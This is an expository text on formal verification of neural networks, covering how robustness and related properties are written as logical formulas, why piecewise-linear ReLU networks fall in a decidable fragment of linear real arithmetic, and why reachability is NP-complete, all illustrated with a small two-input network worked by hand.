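# Decidable Fragments for Verifying Neural Network Robustness

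## Robustness as a logical formula

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a set, including untested ones. Its methods come from formal verification, the older practice of proving that programs and circuits meet a specification. Most of what networks do has no specification. For example, nobody can write down what makes a picture a picture of a dog. Bollig (2026) remarks in his lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that if somebody could, there would probably be no need for the network.

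Robustness avoids this difficulty because it requires only that small changes to an input not change the network's output, which one can state without knowing what a dog looks like. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls it the most-studied correctness property of neural networks and gives the example of a vehicle that fails to recognize a stop sign after light vandalism.

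For a fixed network, input and size of change, the robustness claim is a single logical formula that is either true or false. Whether an algorithm can always determine if such a formula is true depends on the arithmetic in the formula and on the pattern of "for all" and "there exists" at its front. Some combinations have such an algorithm, others provably have none, and at least one important case is still open.

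### A network small enough to check by hand

A feed-forward neural network is a chain of layers. In Bollig's definition, each layer consists of a matrix A and a vector b, both with rational entries, and an activation function f. The layer maps a vector x to f(Ax + b). Training sets the entries of A and b (the weights and biases), which then stay fixed. Without activation functions, the network would be a single affine map (a weighted sum plus a constant for each output). The usual activation in verification work is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A network built from affine maps and ReLUs is piecewise-linear, meaning that its input space splits into finitely many regions and the network is a single affine map on each.

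Here is one with two inputs and three neurons:

s(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1

One hidden neuron computes the ReLU of the sum of the inputs, and the other computes the ReLU of their difference. The output neuron combines these two values into a score s, and the class is "positive" when s is above 0 and "negative" otherwise. At the input (1, 1) the hidden neurons give 2 and 0, so s = 1 and the class is positive. The ReLUs switch on and off along the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 = x2, which cut the plane into four regions.

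Classifiers with many classes usually compute one score per class and pick the class with the highest. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, reduce this case to checking signs by adding an affine layer that subtracts each other class's score from the expected class's score. So the small network's single score is less restrictive than it may seem.

### The claim and its negation

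Local robustness at (1, 1) with radius ε means that every input whose coordinates each differ from 1 by at most ε also gets the class positive:

for all (x1, x2) in the ball, s(x1, x2) > 0

Authors call the set of permitted inputs a ball even when, as here, it is a square. The way of measuring distance matters for the logic. A limit on each coordinate is a pair of linear inequalities, and Bollig's Manhattan distance, the sum of the coordinate changes, is expressible in linear terms too. The ordinary Euclidean distance brings in squares, so the formula stops being linear however simple the network is. (Global robustness makes the same kind of demand on all pairs of nearby inputs in a region, and its formula needs two copies of the network.)

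The negation of the claim is easier to work with:

there exists (x1, x2) in the ball with s(x1, x2) ≤ 0

Albarghouthi gives the general rule that a formula holds under every assignment of values exactly when no assignment satisfies its negation. Solvers therefore search for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the negation of the robustness formula. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) defines a verification query as an existential formula from the start. The answer SAT (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists and the network is not robust, while UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that none exists and the network is robust.

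In the small network, x1 + x2 is positive everywhere in the square when ε is below 1, so the first ReLU leaves it unchanged. Where x1 ≤ x2, the second ReLU outputs 0 and s = x1 + x2 − 1, whose minimum is 1 − 2ε, at the corner (1 − ε, 1 − ε). Where x1 > x2, s = −x1 + 3x2 − 1, whose minimum is 1 − 4ε, at the corner (1 + ε, 1 − ε). The network is therefore robust at (1, 1) exactly when ε is below 1/4. For example, the score is always at least 0.2 when ε = 0.2, but when ε = 0.3 the input (1.3, 0.7) is a counterexample with score −0.2.

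At ε = 1/4 the worst score is exactly 0, so robustness depends on how ties are treated. The strict condition s > 0 fails, while the condition s ≥ 0, used by Szász and colleagues, would hold. The distance from (1, 1) to the decision boundary, the set where s = 0, is also 1/4. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) starts from this distance and certifies robustness by showing that the distance exceeds a given bound.

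### The whole formula

A solver needs an explicit description of the network. The usual encoding has one variable for each neuron and one constraint describing what that neuron computes. Here, the variables are h1 and h2 for the hidden neurons and s for the output. The symbols ∧, ∨ and → mean "and", "or" and "implies".

```
Ball:      1 − ε ≤ x1 ≤ 1 + ε  ∧  1 − ε ≤ x2 ≤ 1 + ε
Neuron 1:  (x1 + x2 > 0 ∧ h1 = x1 + x2) ∨ (x1 + x2 ≤ 0 ∧ h1 = 0)
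Neuron 2:  (x1 − x2 > 0 ∧ h2 = x1 − x2) ∨ (x1 − x2 ≤ 0 ∧ h2 = 0)
Output:    s = h1 − 2·h2 − 1

Robustness:
  ∀x1 ∀x2 ∀h1 ∀h2 ∀s
  (Ball ∧ Neuron 1 ∧ Neuron 2 ∧ Output → s > 0)

Search for a counterexample:
  ∃x1 ∃x2 ∃h1 ∃h2 ∃s
  (Ball ∧ Neuron 1 ∧ Neuron 2 ∧ Output ∧ s ≤ 0)
```

In both formulas, ε is a fixed number such as 0.2. With ε = 0.3, one solution of the search is x1 = 1.3, x2 = 0.7, h1 = 2, h2 = 0.6, s = −0.2, which anyone can check by running the network on x1 and x2. Because the weights are known, every multiplication is by a constant. For a given activation function and number of incoming connections, each neuron adds a piece of constant size, so the formula grows linearly with the size of the network, as Wurm (2026) notes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*.

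*VNN-LIB 2.0*, by Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), describes the standard file format for such queries. A query contains the bounds on the inputs and the condition on the output, while the neurons are in a separate network file, the same one that users deploy. A query's assertions contain no quantifiers, and the question is always whether some input satisfies all of them. The assertions may multiply variables together, so a query need not be linear.

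These questions concern one given network. *CheckINN* (Desmartin, Passmore and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them from claims about every network with a certain structure, which usually need proof by induction.

### Theory, fragment, alternation

The formula has no truth value until a theory fixes what its symbols mean. Isac and colleagues work with theories that consist of all the true sentences about one structure, such as the real numbers with addition and order. The choice of structure matters even for the small network. With ε = 0.3, the robustness formula is false over the reals because of the point (1.3, 0.7), but true over the integers because (1, 1) is then the only point in the ball.

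Linear real arithmetic (LRA) is the natural theory for the example. Its variables range over the reals, and its terms are sums of constants and rational multiples of variables. Its formulas are built from comparisons between terms, using "not", "or", "there exists" and anything definable from these.

A fragment is the set of formulas that use only certain operations and certain patterns of quantifiers. The robustness formula is in the fragment of LRA that allows only "for all" quantifiers at the front, so robustness is a universal property. The search for a counterexample is in the quantifier-free fragment, because we can drop the leading "there exists" and let the solver find values for the free variables.

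A quantifier alternation is a change from "for all" to "there exists", or back. Wurm explains that robustness can be expressed without one, even if the formula is first written as "for all inputs in the ball there exist h1, h2 and s that fit the network, with s > 0". The inputs determine the values of all neurons, so requiring s > 0 for some values that fit is equivalent to requiring it for all values that fit, and the variables for neurons can share the quantifier of the inputs.

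Real alternation looks different. Suppose that somebody can set x2 once and for all, and wants the class positive whatever x1 turns out to be between 0.7 and 1.3:

there exists x2 such that for all x1 between 0.7 and 1.3, s(x1, x2) > 0

This has the same form as Wurm's question of whether a network contains a backdoor trigger, which is a patch that forces one class on every image that carries it. For the small network the answer is yes, because setting x2 = 1 keeps the score at 0.7 or more. A search might first try x2 = 0.7, which fails at x1 = 1.3. This counterexample rules out x2 = 0.7 but leaves infinitely many other candidates, whereas a single counterexample is enough to disprove a universal property.

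### Sound, complete and decidable

A class of formulas is decidable when one algorithm gives the correct answer on every member in finite time. The notion is only useful for classes, because a single formula can always be decided by a program that just prints the right answer, such as "true" at ε = 0.2. The hand calculation above suggests how to decide quantifier-free LRA by going through the possible on/off patterns of the ReLUs. Each pattern leaves a problem with only linear constraints, which standard methods solve in finitely many steps. Bollig proves that all of LRA is decidable, whatever the pattern of quantifiers.

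Soundness and completeness are properties of procedures. A procedure is sound if every answer it gives is correct, but a sound procedure may give no answer. Interval arithmetic, for example, pushes a lower and an upper bound through the network layer by layer. For ε = 0.2 it finds that x1 + x2 lies between 1.6 and 2.4 and that x1 − x2 lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so h1 is at least 1.6 and h2 is at most 0.4. The lower bound for the score is then 1.6 − 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. Because this is below 0, the procedure returns "unknown", although the true minimum is 0.2. The bound is too low because interval arithmetic bounds h1 and h2 separately. The smallest h1 occurs at (0.8, 0.8) and the largest h2 at (1.2, 0.8), and no single input produces both. For general ε the bound is 1 − 6ε, so interval arithmetic proves robustness up to ε = 1/6 and fails to prove it between 1/6 and 1/4.

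The formula at ε = 0.2 thus lies in a decidable fragment and the property is true, but a sound solver still cannot prove it. Decidability means that some procedure settles every formula in the fragment, but a particular solver may not. *FAME* (2026), a work on explaining network decisions, describes the same "don't know" outcome for abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes interval arithmetic. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists Fast-Lin, a method for ReLU networks, as incomplete.

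Procedures can also fail in the other direction, by reporting "robust" when the network is not. At ε = 0.26, the network is no longer robust, but the counterexamples fill only a small triangle near the corner (1.26, 0.74), about a thousandth of the square's area. A procedure that tests a hundred random points from the square and reports "robust" if it finds no counterexample is unsound, because the points all miss the triangle about nine times out of ten.

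Oddly, this procedure counts as complete under one common definition. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns "true" whenever the property is true, and the sampler does this because it cannot find a counterexample where none exists. They say the same of adversarial attacks in general, and warn that terminology varies. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) has a similar notion, in which completeness rules out false alarms. Under the 2019 survey's definition, the solver must also never return "unknown", and termination is a separate requirement. Isac and colleagues define completeness as termination on every query, and soundness as the correctness of both possible answers. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a complete verifier to produce a proof or a counterexample for any network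 in finite time.

From here on, a "complete" procedure is one that is sound and, given enough time and memory, ends with a definite answer on every formula of its fragment. A fragment is decidable exactly when it has a complete procedure.

Albarghouthi also calls an encoding sound if it misses no behaviour of the network and complete if it adds none. Suppose that for ε = 0.2 we replace the constraint for neuron 2 with the simpler 0 ≤ h2 ≤ 0.4. Every behaviour of the network still satisfies the formula, so an UNSAT answer would prove robustness. But the new formula has the solution x1 = x2 = 0.8, h2 = 0.4, s = −0.2, whereas the network computes h2 = 0 and s = 0.6 for that input. Even a complete solver therefore returns a false alarm on this encoding.

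### Which arithmetic the formula needs

Linear real arithmetic is enough for the small network and every other piecewise-linear network with rational weights. Nonlinear real arithmetic adds multiplication of variables, which networks with polynomial activation functions require. The small network would also require it if its weight −2 became an unknown w, because the output constraint would then contain the product w·h2. Real arithmetic with the exponential function covers smooth activations such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Its decidability has been an open problem since the 1950s, according to Isac and colleagues. Fixed-width arithmetic replaces the reals with the finitely many integers or floating-point numbers of a given format, so a formula can represent the deployed network's computation bit for bit.

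Solvers use different methods for linear and polynomial arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues describe how Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver, applies a version of the simplex method to linear real arithmetic and an algebraic procedure to polynomials. They add that polynomial arithmetic does not cover the other nonlinear activations in use, which is one reason solvers usually support only piecewise-linear ones.

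### What proofs, experiments and implementation checks establish

A proof of decidability guarantees that an algorithm can always find the answer, but it gives no useful bound on the running time. The small network has only four on/off patterns, so checking them all is quick. With 300 ReLUs there are 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90, and checking them all would still give an answer but would take far too long. Complexity results give more precise bounds on running time, but usually for the worst case, and a trained network may be far from it.

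Experiments measure running times for the specific networks, properties and machines tested. Since 2020, developers of verification tools have compared them on common benchmarks in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge. A fast result on one benchmark is weak evidence about a network that differs in size or training, and a timeout does not show that the problem is undecidable.

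Showing that the formula describes the network that runs requires checking the implementation, which neither a decidability proof nor a running time does. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers target the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed program computes in floating point, where even the order of additions can change a sum. They construct networks that behave well over the real numbers but not when deployed. VNN-LIB 2.0 makes this gap explicit. An author who gives a query's variables the type "real" permits the solver to reason over real numbers and accepts that the result may be wrong for the program.

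At ε = 0.2499, the small network is robust over the reals, with a worst score of 0.0004. Neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so a proof over the reals does not establish which class a 16-bit version of the network would return near that corner.

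## Decidability proofs for piecewise-linear networks

For ReLU networks with rational weights, an algorithm can decide every property expressible with linear comparisons, "not", "or", "there exists" and the networks' input-output relations. Bollig proves this by translating the property into linear real arithmetic (LRA) and then deciding the resulting formula. Requiring rational weights excludes almost nothing in practice, since every finite floating-point number is rational.

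### Neural network logic

Bollig states properties in a language called neural network logic, which is LRA with one addition:

```
terms:     t ::= a·x  |  b  |  t + t
formulas:  φ ::= t ≤ t  |  ¬φ  |  φ ∨ φ  |  ∃x φ
               |  N(x1, ..., xm) = (y1, ..., yn)
```

Here a and b are rational numbers, x and the numbered letters are real variables, and N is a specific network with m inputs and n outputs. The last kind of formula is the one being added, and it is true when N maps the values of x1, ..., xm to the values of y1, ..., yn. Other symbols are abbreviations. For example, ∀x φ is short for ¬∃x ¬φ. The logic is "first-order" because its quantifiers range only over real numbers, not over sets, functions or networks.

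A formula may mention several networks, or the same network several times. Robustness of the small network at (1, 1) mentions it once:

∀x1 ∀x2 ∀s (Ball ∧ N(x1, x2) = s → s > 0)

This formula has no variables for the hidden neurons. The translation puts them back.

### From layers to linear arithmetic

Take a single layer with weights a_ij and biases b_i. If its activation is the identity, the relation between inputs and outputs is already linear, with one equation y_i = b_i + a_i1·x1 + ... + a_im·xm for each output. If its activation is ReLU, each output needs an extra variable z for the value that enters the ReLU:

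```
∃z ( z = b_i + a_i1·x1 + ... + a_im·xm
     ∧ ( (z ≤ 0 ∧ y_i = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ y_i = z) ) )
```

Suppose the formula F(x, z) describes the first few layers of a network and G(z, y) describes the next one. The formula ∃z (F(x, z) ∧ G(z, y)) then describes the longer network, where z contains one variable for each output of the first few layers. If the longer network maps x to y, the actual outputs of those layers are values of z that make the formula true. Conversely, F(x, z) is true only for those outputs, so if the formula is true, the network maps x to y. Repeating this step covers a network of any depth.

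For the small network, the intermediate variables are h1 and h2, and the result is the encoding from the first section:

N(x1, x2) = s becomes ∃h1 ∃h2 (Neuron 1 ∧ Neuron 2 ∧ s = h1 − 2·h2 − 1)

The last step replaces every N(x) = y in the property with the network's formula. This is valid anywhere, even under a negation, because the equation and the formula are true for exactly the same values. To keep a negation from turning the intermediate "there exists" into "for all", Bollig writes "N does not map x to y" as "N maps x to some y′, and y′ differs from y". The whole translation runs in polynomial time.

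### Other layers that fit

Wurm's general condition for the argument is that the activation function's graph must be a Boolean combination of half-spaces with rational coefficients. Such a function has finitely many pieces, each given by a linear equation on an interval with rational endpoints. Leaky ReLU, the sign function and step functions with rational steps all satisfy the condition, even though the last two are discontinuous.

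Max pooling outputs the largest of several values. The formula requires the output to equal one of the values and to be at least as large as each of them. ReLUs can also compute the maximum, since max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2).

A convolution applies the same few weights at every position of an image. As Bollig notes, it is an ordinary layer in which many weights are 0, and the repeated weights do not affect the logic.

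Batch normalization subtracts a mean from each value, divides by a standard deviation, then rescales and shifts the result. After training, the mean and standard deviation are usually fixed numbers, so the layer is affine and can be encoded in linear arithmetic as long as the stored factors are rational. If the network computed these statistics from its current input, the formula would have a variable in the denominator and would no longer be linear.

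Many classifiers end with softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so for questions about the predicted class we can drop it and compare the scores directly.

### Eliminating quantifiers

The second stage must decide an arbitrary LRA formula. One way is quantifier elimination, which removes quantifiers one at a time, from the innermost outward, and keeps the formula equivalent to the original at each step.

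We only need a way to remove "there exists x", because "for all x" is "there exists x" with a negation before and after it. We first push any negations inward until they reach the comparisons, where "not t ≤ u" becomes u < t. We then rewrite the formula as a disjunction of conjunctions. Some x satisfies a disjunction exactly when some x satisfies one of its disjuncts, so we can treat each conjunction separately.

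To eliminate x from a conjunction, we solve each comparison containing x for x, which gives a lower bound, an upper bound, or, for an equation, both. Some real number satisfies all the bounds exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound, or strictly less if either of the two is strict. Fourier–Motzkin elimination therefore replaces the comparisons containing x with these comparisons between lower and upper bounds, one for each pair. This doesn't work over the integers, since no integer satisfies 1/4 ≤ x ≤ 3/4 even though 1/4 ≤ 3/4. Once we have eliminated every quantifier, a formula without free variables contains only comparisons between rational numbers, which we can check directly.

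Now apply the method to the search for a counterexample in the small network, with ε as a free variable:

∃x1 ∃x2 ∃h1 ∃h2 ∃s (Ball ∧ Neuron 1 ∧ Neuron 2 ∧ Output ∧ s ≤ 0)

The equations let us substitute for s, h1 and h2 immediately. Four cases remain, one for each on/off pattern of the two ReLUs.

Start with x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 > 0. The score is x1 + x2 − 1, so s ≤ 0 means x1 ≤ 1 − x2, and the bounds on x1 are:

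```
lower:  1 − ε ≤ x1     −x2 < x1
upper:  x1 ≤ 1 + ε     x1 ≤ x2     x1 ≤ 1 − x2
```

Two lower and three upper bounds give six comparisons. One of them, −x2 < 1 − x2, is always true, and another, 1 − ε ≤ 1 + ε, just says that ε ≥ 0. Solving the rest for x2 and adding the ball's own limits on x2 gives:

```
lower:  1 − ε ≤ x2     0 < x2     −1 − ε < x2
upper:  x2 ≤ ε         x2 ≤ 1 + ε
```

The pair 1 − ε ≤ ε gives ε ≥ 1/2, which implies every other pair. This case therefore contains a counterexample exactly when ε ≥ 1/2.

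Next take x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 > 0, where the score is −x1 + 3·x2 − 1:

```
lower:  1 − ε ≤ x1     −x2 < x1     x2 < x1     3·x2 − 1 ≤ x1
upper:  x1 ≤ 1 + ε
```

Comparing the last lower bound with the upper bound gives x2 ≤ (2 + ε)/3. The ball requires 1 − ε ≤ x2, so eliminating x2 gives 1 − ε ≤ (2 + ε)/3, which simplifies to ε ≥ 1/4. The other pairs again add no new constraints.

In the two remaining cases x1 + x2 ≤ 0, so the first ReLU is off and the score is at most −1. Elimination gives ε ≥ 1 when x1 ≤ x2 and ε > 1 when x1 > x2. The whole region x1 ≤ x2 therefore contributes ε ≥ 1/2, the whole region x1 > x2 contributes ε ≥ 1/4, and their disjunction is ε ≥ 1/4. Robustness is the negation, ε < 1/4. Without using geometry, the procedure gives the same threshold that the first section found by minimizing the score by hand.

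The method works for any quantifier pattern. We asked earlier whether some x2 makes the class positive for every x1 between 0.7 and 1.3. Eliminating x1 from "some x1 in the range gives s ≤ 0" leaves x2 ≤ 23/30, so the class is positive for every x1 in the range exactly when x2 > 23/30. Such an x2 exists, so the answer is yes. This method also gives every suitable x2, whereas the earlier argument found only x2 = 1.

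This is a poor algorithm in practice because eliminating one variable can turn n lower and n upper bounds into n² comparisons, and the next elimination starts with all of them.

### Deciding the same formulas with automata

Bollig's own proof uses automata, an approach he traces back to Büchi. He writes real numbers as infinite words and builds, for each formula, a finite automaton that accepts exactly the words for which the formula is true.

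A word encodes a number as a sign, finitely many binary digits, a point and infinitely many further digits. Some numbers have more than one word, such as 6.5, which is both +110•1000... and +110•0111..., and the machines have to treat these as equal. A machine reads several numbers on parallel tracks with their points aligned, one digit of each number at a time.

The machines are Büchi automata, which have finitely many states and accept an infinite word if some run on it visits a final state infinitely often. Bollig first builds automata for the basic relations. The one for addition checks the digits column by column and tracks the carry in its states. Multiplication by a whole number combines doubling and addition (5x is x + 4x, for example), and multiplication by a fraction reduces to this case because x = (m/n)·y is equivalent to n·x = m·y. An automaton can recognize a rational constant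 because the constant's binary digits eventually repeat.

The logical symbols then correspond to operations on automata:

- For "or", take the union of the two accepted sets of words.
- For "not", take the complement and discard anything that does not encode a number.
- For "there exists x", erase the track of x.

Erasing a track can leave an automaton that accepts a number only with leading zeros. For example, in ∃y (y = x + 4) at x = 1, y is 101 in binary, so the two-track automaton accepts x only when it is padded to 001. After the track for y is erased, the automaton would still reject 1 and 01, so a further construction adds these shorter forms.

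When all variables are gone, the automaton reads an alphabet with a single letter. The formula is true exactly when the automaton accepts some word, and checking this takes time linear in the number of states and transitions.

With ε left free in the example, the automaton for "a counterexample exists" keeps one track. It accepts words with a plus sign and a 1 either before the point or in the first two places after it. It also accepts words such as +0•00111..., the other way to write 1/4. So the automaton and the formula ε ≥ 1/4 describe the same set.

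Alternating erasure with complementation can make the automata grow exponentially, although Bollig cites Klaedtke's double-exponential bound on the size of the smallest automata of a suitable kind. The same proof also works for LRA extended with a predicate for "x is an integer", so a formula can restrict an image's pixels to whole numbers from 0 to 255.

### Properties by quantifier pattern

Both methods decide formulas with any pattern of quantifiers, but the pattern affects how much computation they need and determines which solvers can help. In the formulas below, x and y are vectors, R(x) means that x is in a given region, d is a distance, and class(y) is the class with the highest score in y.

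| Property | Formula | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness at c, class k | ∀x ∀y (d(x, c) ≤ ε ∧ N(x) = y → class(y) = k) | universal |
| Global robustness | ∀x ∀x′ ∀y ∀y′ (R(x) ∧ R(x′) ∧ d(x, x′) ≤ ε ∧ N(x) = y ∧ N(x′) = y′ → class(y) = class(y′)) | universal |
| Fairness | the same, with "x and x′ agree on all non-sensitive inputs" in place of d(x, x′) ≤ ε | universal |
| Equivalence of N and M | ∀x ∀y ∀y′ (R(x) ∧ N(x) = y ∧ M(x) = y′ → class(y) = class(y′)) | universal |
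| Injectivity | ∀x ∀x′ ∀y (N(x) = y ∧ N(x′) = y → x = x′) | universal |
| Surjectivity | ∀y ∃x N(x) = y | for all, there exists |
| Backdoor trigger for class k | ∃t ∀x ∀y (R(x) ∧ N(x with patch t) = y → class(y) = k) | there exists, for all |

One or two inputs are enough to refute any of the universal properties. For example, the small network is not injective, because (1, 1) and (0.5, 1.5) both have score 1. If x1 is a sensitive feature, the network is also unfair on the square from 0.7 to 1.3, because at x2 = 0.7 the class is positive for x1 = 0.7 and negative for x1 = 1.3.

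Equivalence is useful for replacing a large network with a smaller one. On the ball of radius 0.2 around (1, 1), the small network is equivalent to a network that always outputs "positive".

Wurm adds two more universal properties. Monotonicity means the output never falls when a chosen input rises. Regulators require this of some credit scores. The small network is monotone in x2 but not in x1, since moving from (1, 1) to (1.3, 1) lowers the score from 1 to 0.7. Non-interference means the secret part of an input has no effect on the output. Wurm reduces it to equivalence by giving two copies of the network the same public inputs and separate secret ones, so an existing equivalence checker can decide it.

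Surjectivity is different because the input has to depend on the requested output. The small network is surjective because it outputs any y ≥ −1 at x1 = x2 = (y + 1)/2, and any y < −1 at x1 = −(y + 1)/4 and x2 = (y + 1)/4. A single input cannot show whether a network is surjective.

A formula with alternating quantifiers can be equivalent to one with only universal quantifiers. Bollig formalizes permutation invariance, the property that reordering the inputs does not change the output, as "for all inputs there exists an output that the network gives for every ordering". Since the network's output is unique, we can instead write "for all inputs and outputs, if the network gives this output for one ordering, it gives it for every ordering", which uses only universal quantifiers.

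### Two copies of one network

Global robustness compares the network's behaviour on two inputs, so N appears twice in its formula. The translation replaces each occurrence with a copy of the network's formula, using the same weights but separate variables. For the small network these are x1, x2, h1, h2, s and x1′, x2′, h1′, h2′, s′. The second copy doubles the size of the formula but squares the number of on/off patterns, from 4 to 16 here and from 2^300 to 2^600 for a network with 300 ReLUs.

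Requiring the same class for all nearby pairs is usually too strict. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, observes that a network with more than one class hardly ever meets this requirement over the whole input space, even if ties count as agreement. Two areas with different classes would need a strip of width ε between them in which both classes tie. The small network has no such strip. It classifies (1.25, 0.75), which has score 0, as negative and (1.25, 0.76) as positive, and for any ε above 0 there are pairs within ε of each other that have different classes.

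The usual alternative limits the change in the output:

```
∀x1 ∀x2 ∀x1′ ∀x2′ ∀s ∀s′
( N(x1, x2) = s  ∧  N(x1′, x2′) = s′
  ∧  −ε ≤ x1 − x1′ ≤ ε  ∧  −ε ≤ x2 − x2′ ≤ ε
  →  −δ ≤ s − s′ ≤ δ )
```

The small network satisfies this over the whole plane exactly when δ ≥ 4ε. In the region where s = −x1 + 3·x2 − 1, lowering x1 by ε and raising x2 by ε adds 4ε to the score, and the score is no steeper in any other region.

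The 2024 paper also turns this property into a question about equivalence. Wurm builds a larger network that runs N on x and on x plus an offset, and outputs by how much the two results differ beyond δ. N is globally robust exactly when the larger network always outputs 0. To keep each offset between −ε and ε without an extra constraint, a few neurons compute it from an unrestricted input u as 2ε·(ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1) − 1/2). (The paper prints the factor as ε, which would cover only half the range.)

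### Which distances stay linear

A limit on the largest coordinate change is linear, as in the formula above, but a limit on the sum of the changes involves absolute values. Bollig adds a variable z_i for each coordinate, sets it to x_i − x_i′ or x_i′ − x_i, whichever is not negative, and requires z_1 + ... + z_m ≤ ε. The inputs determine these new variables, so global robustness can still be expressed with only universal quantifiers.

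No LRA formula can replace the squares in the Euclidean distance. Quantifier elimination turns every LRA formula into a combination of finitely many linear inequalities, which can describe a polygon but not a disc. Wurm notes that among the p-norm distances, only the largest change and the sum of changes give linear constraints.

If distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate, the small network is robust at (1, 1) exactly when the radius is below 1/4. If it is measured by the sum of the absolute changes, the radius must be below 1/3. For Euclidean distance, the threshold is 1/√10 (about 0.316), the distance from (1, 1) to the line −x1 + 3·x2 = 1. This threshold is irrational, whereas elimination in LRA can produce only rational thresholds.

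LRA can still give a partial answer for Euclidean distance. The disc of radius ε lies inside the square of the same radius, so a robustness proof for the square also holds for the disc. But for radii from 1/4 up to 0.316, the square contains a counterexample and the disc does not. An exact answer needs nonlinear real arithmetic, which Tarski proved decidable.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB query format assumed one network with one input array and one output array. To state global robustness or equivalence, users had to merge the networks into a single file. Roy and colleagues object that solvers cannot share bounds between copies of the same network after this merge, and that the merged file is not the network people deploy. Version 1.0 also had no formal syntax, and solvers came to accept incompatible variants of it.

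In version 2.0, a query can declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs. It can mark two of them as the same network with "equal-to", or as networks with the same structure but different weights with "isomorphic-to". The second option suits comparisons between a network and a version of it with less precise weights. A query can also name values inside a network and constrain them. Here is global robustness of the small network for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, without the version line:

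```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output S real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input Z real [2])
  (declare-output T real [1]))
(assert (<= (- X[0] Z[0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- Z[0] X[0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- X[1] Z[1]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- Z[1] X[1]) 0.1))
(assert (> (- S[0] T[0]) 0.4))
```

A solution to the query would be a counterexample, and the correct answer is UNSAT. The last inequality needs only one direction because the solver may swap the two inputs. If we change 0.4 to 0.39, the inputs (2, 1) and (2.1, 0.9) become a solution, with scores 0 and −0.4.

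The sum of changes is harder to write because a query's only variables are those of its networks, which rules out the helper variables z_i. A user can instead list one inequality for every combination of signs, which takes four inequalities for two inputs but 2^784 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. The user can also declare an additional network that computes the distance.

A query is satisfiable if some inputs satisfy all its assertions, so it can express the search for a counterexample to each universal property in the table. For injectivity, for instance, the query needs two copies of the network with equal outputs and at least one differing input. Solvers need not support all of this, and a solver may report that it accepts only queries with a single network.

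A single query cannot express either surjectivity or the backdoor trigger property, because the format does not allow a "for all" inside a "there exists" or the reverse. A query can only check the inner condition for one fixed choice of the outer variable, such as whether some input gives the score −3, or whether one particular patch ever fails to force the class.

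## Proofs of how costly each kind of property is

The quantifier patterns that VNN-LIB 2.0 leaves out are, in general, also the more expensive ones to decide. Complexity theory makes this precise by sorting yes/no problems into classes according to how the work grows with the length of the input:

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length.
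- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- coNP contains the problems in which every "no" answer has such a certificate.
- The polynomial hierarchy extends NP and coNP to statements such as "there is a short string u such that, for every short string v, a simple condition holds", with one level for each block of quantifiers.
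- ∃R contains the problems that translate in polynomial time into the question of whether some polynomial equations and inequalities have a common real solution.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but every known algorithm for an NP-complete problem takes more than polynomial time in the worst case.

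### A short certificate for a counterexample

The reachability problem is to decide, for a given network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, whether some permitted input leads to a permitted output. Searching for a counterexample to robustness is one case of this problem. In the 2017 paper that introduced the Reluplex solver, Katz and colleagues claimed that reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange confirmed the claim with a new proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). Their extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), explains what was wrong with the 2017 proof.

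A counterexample can serve as a certificate only if it is short enough to write down, so that anyone can run the network on it and check the result. According to Sälzer and Lange, the 2017 paper used the counterexample as its certificate. The paper gave no reason why any counterexample, which consists of real numbers, should be that short.

Sälzer and Lange use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs as the certificate instead, which takes one bit per ReLU. Fixing the pattern leaves a linear program (a set of linear constraints), which known algorithms solve in polynomial time. For the small network at ε = 0.3, the certificate is "both on", which leaves these constraints:

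```
0.7 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.3     0.7 ≤ x2 ≤ 1.3
x1 + x2 ≥ 0        x1 − x2 ≥ 0
−x1 + 3·x2 − 1 ≤ 0
```

The point (1.3, 0.7) satisfies them all. The pattern "first on, second off" has no solution at this ε, but membership in NP only requires that at least one certificate works.

The argument also gives the missing bound on the length of a counterexample. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one of polynomial length, so if any counterexample exists, a short one does too. The proof extends to every piecewise-linear activation if the certificate lists the active piece of each neuron. It also shows that reachability is in P when the number of ReLUs is capped at a constant such as 20, because an algorithm can try all 2^20 activation patterns.

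### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

To show that reachability is NP-hard, we translate a problem already known to be NP-hard into it. The usual choice is 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a conjunction of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or", and the question is whether some choice of truth values makes the whole formula true. Take this formula with two clauses:

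(A ∨ B ∨ C) ∧ (¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C)

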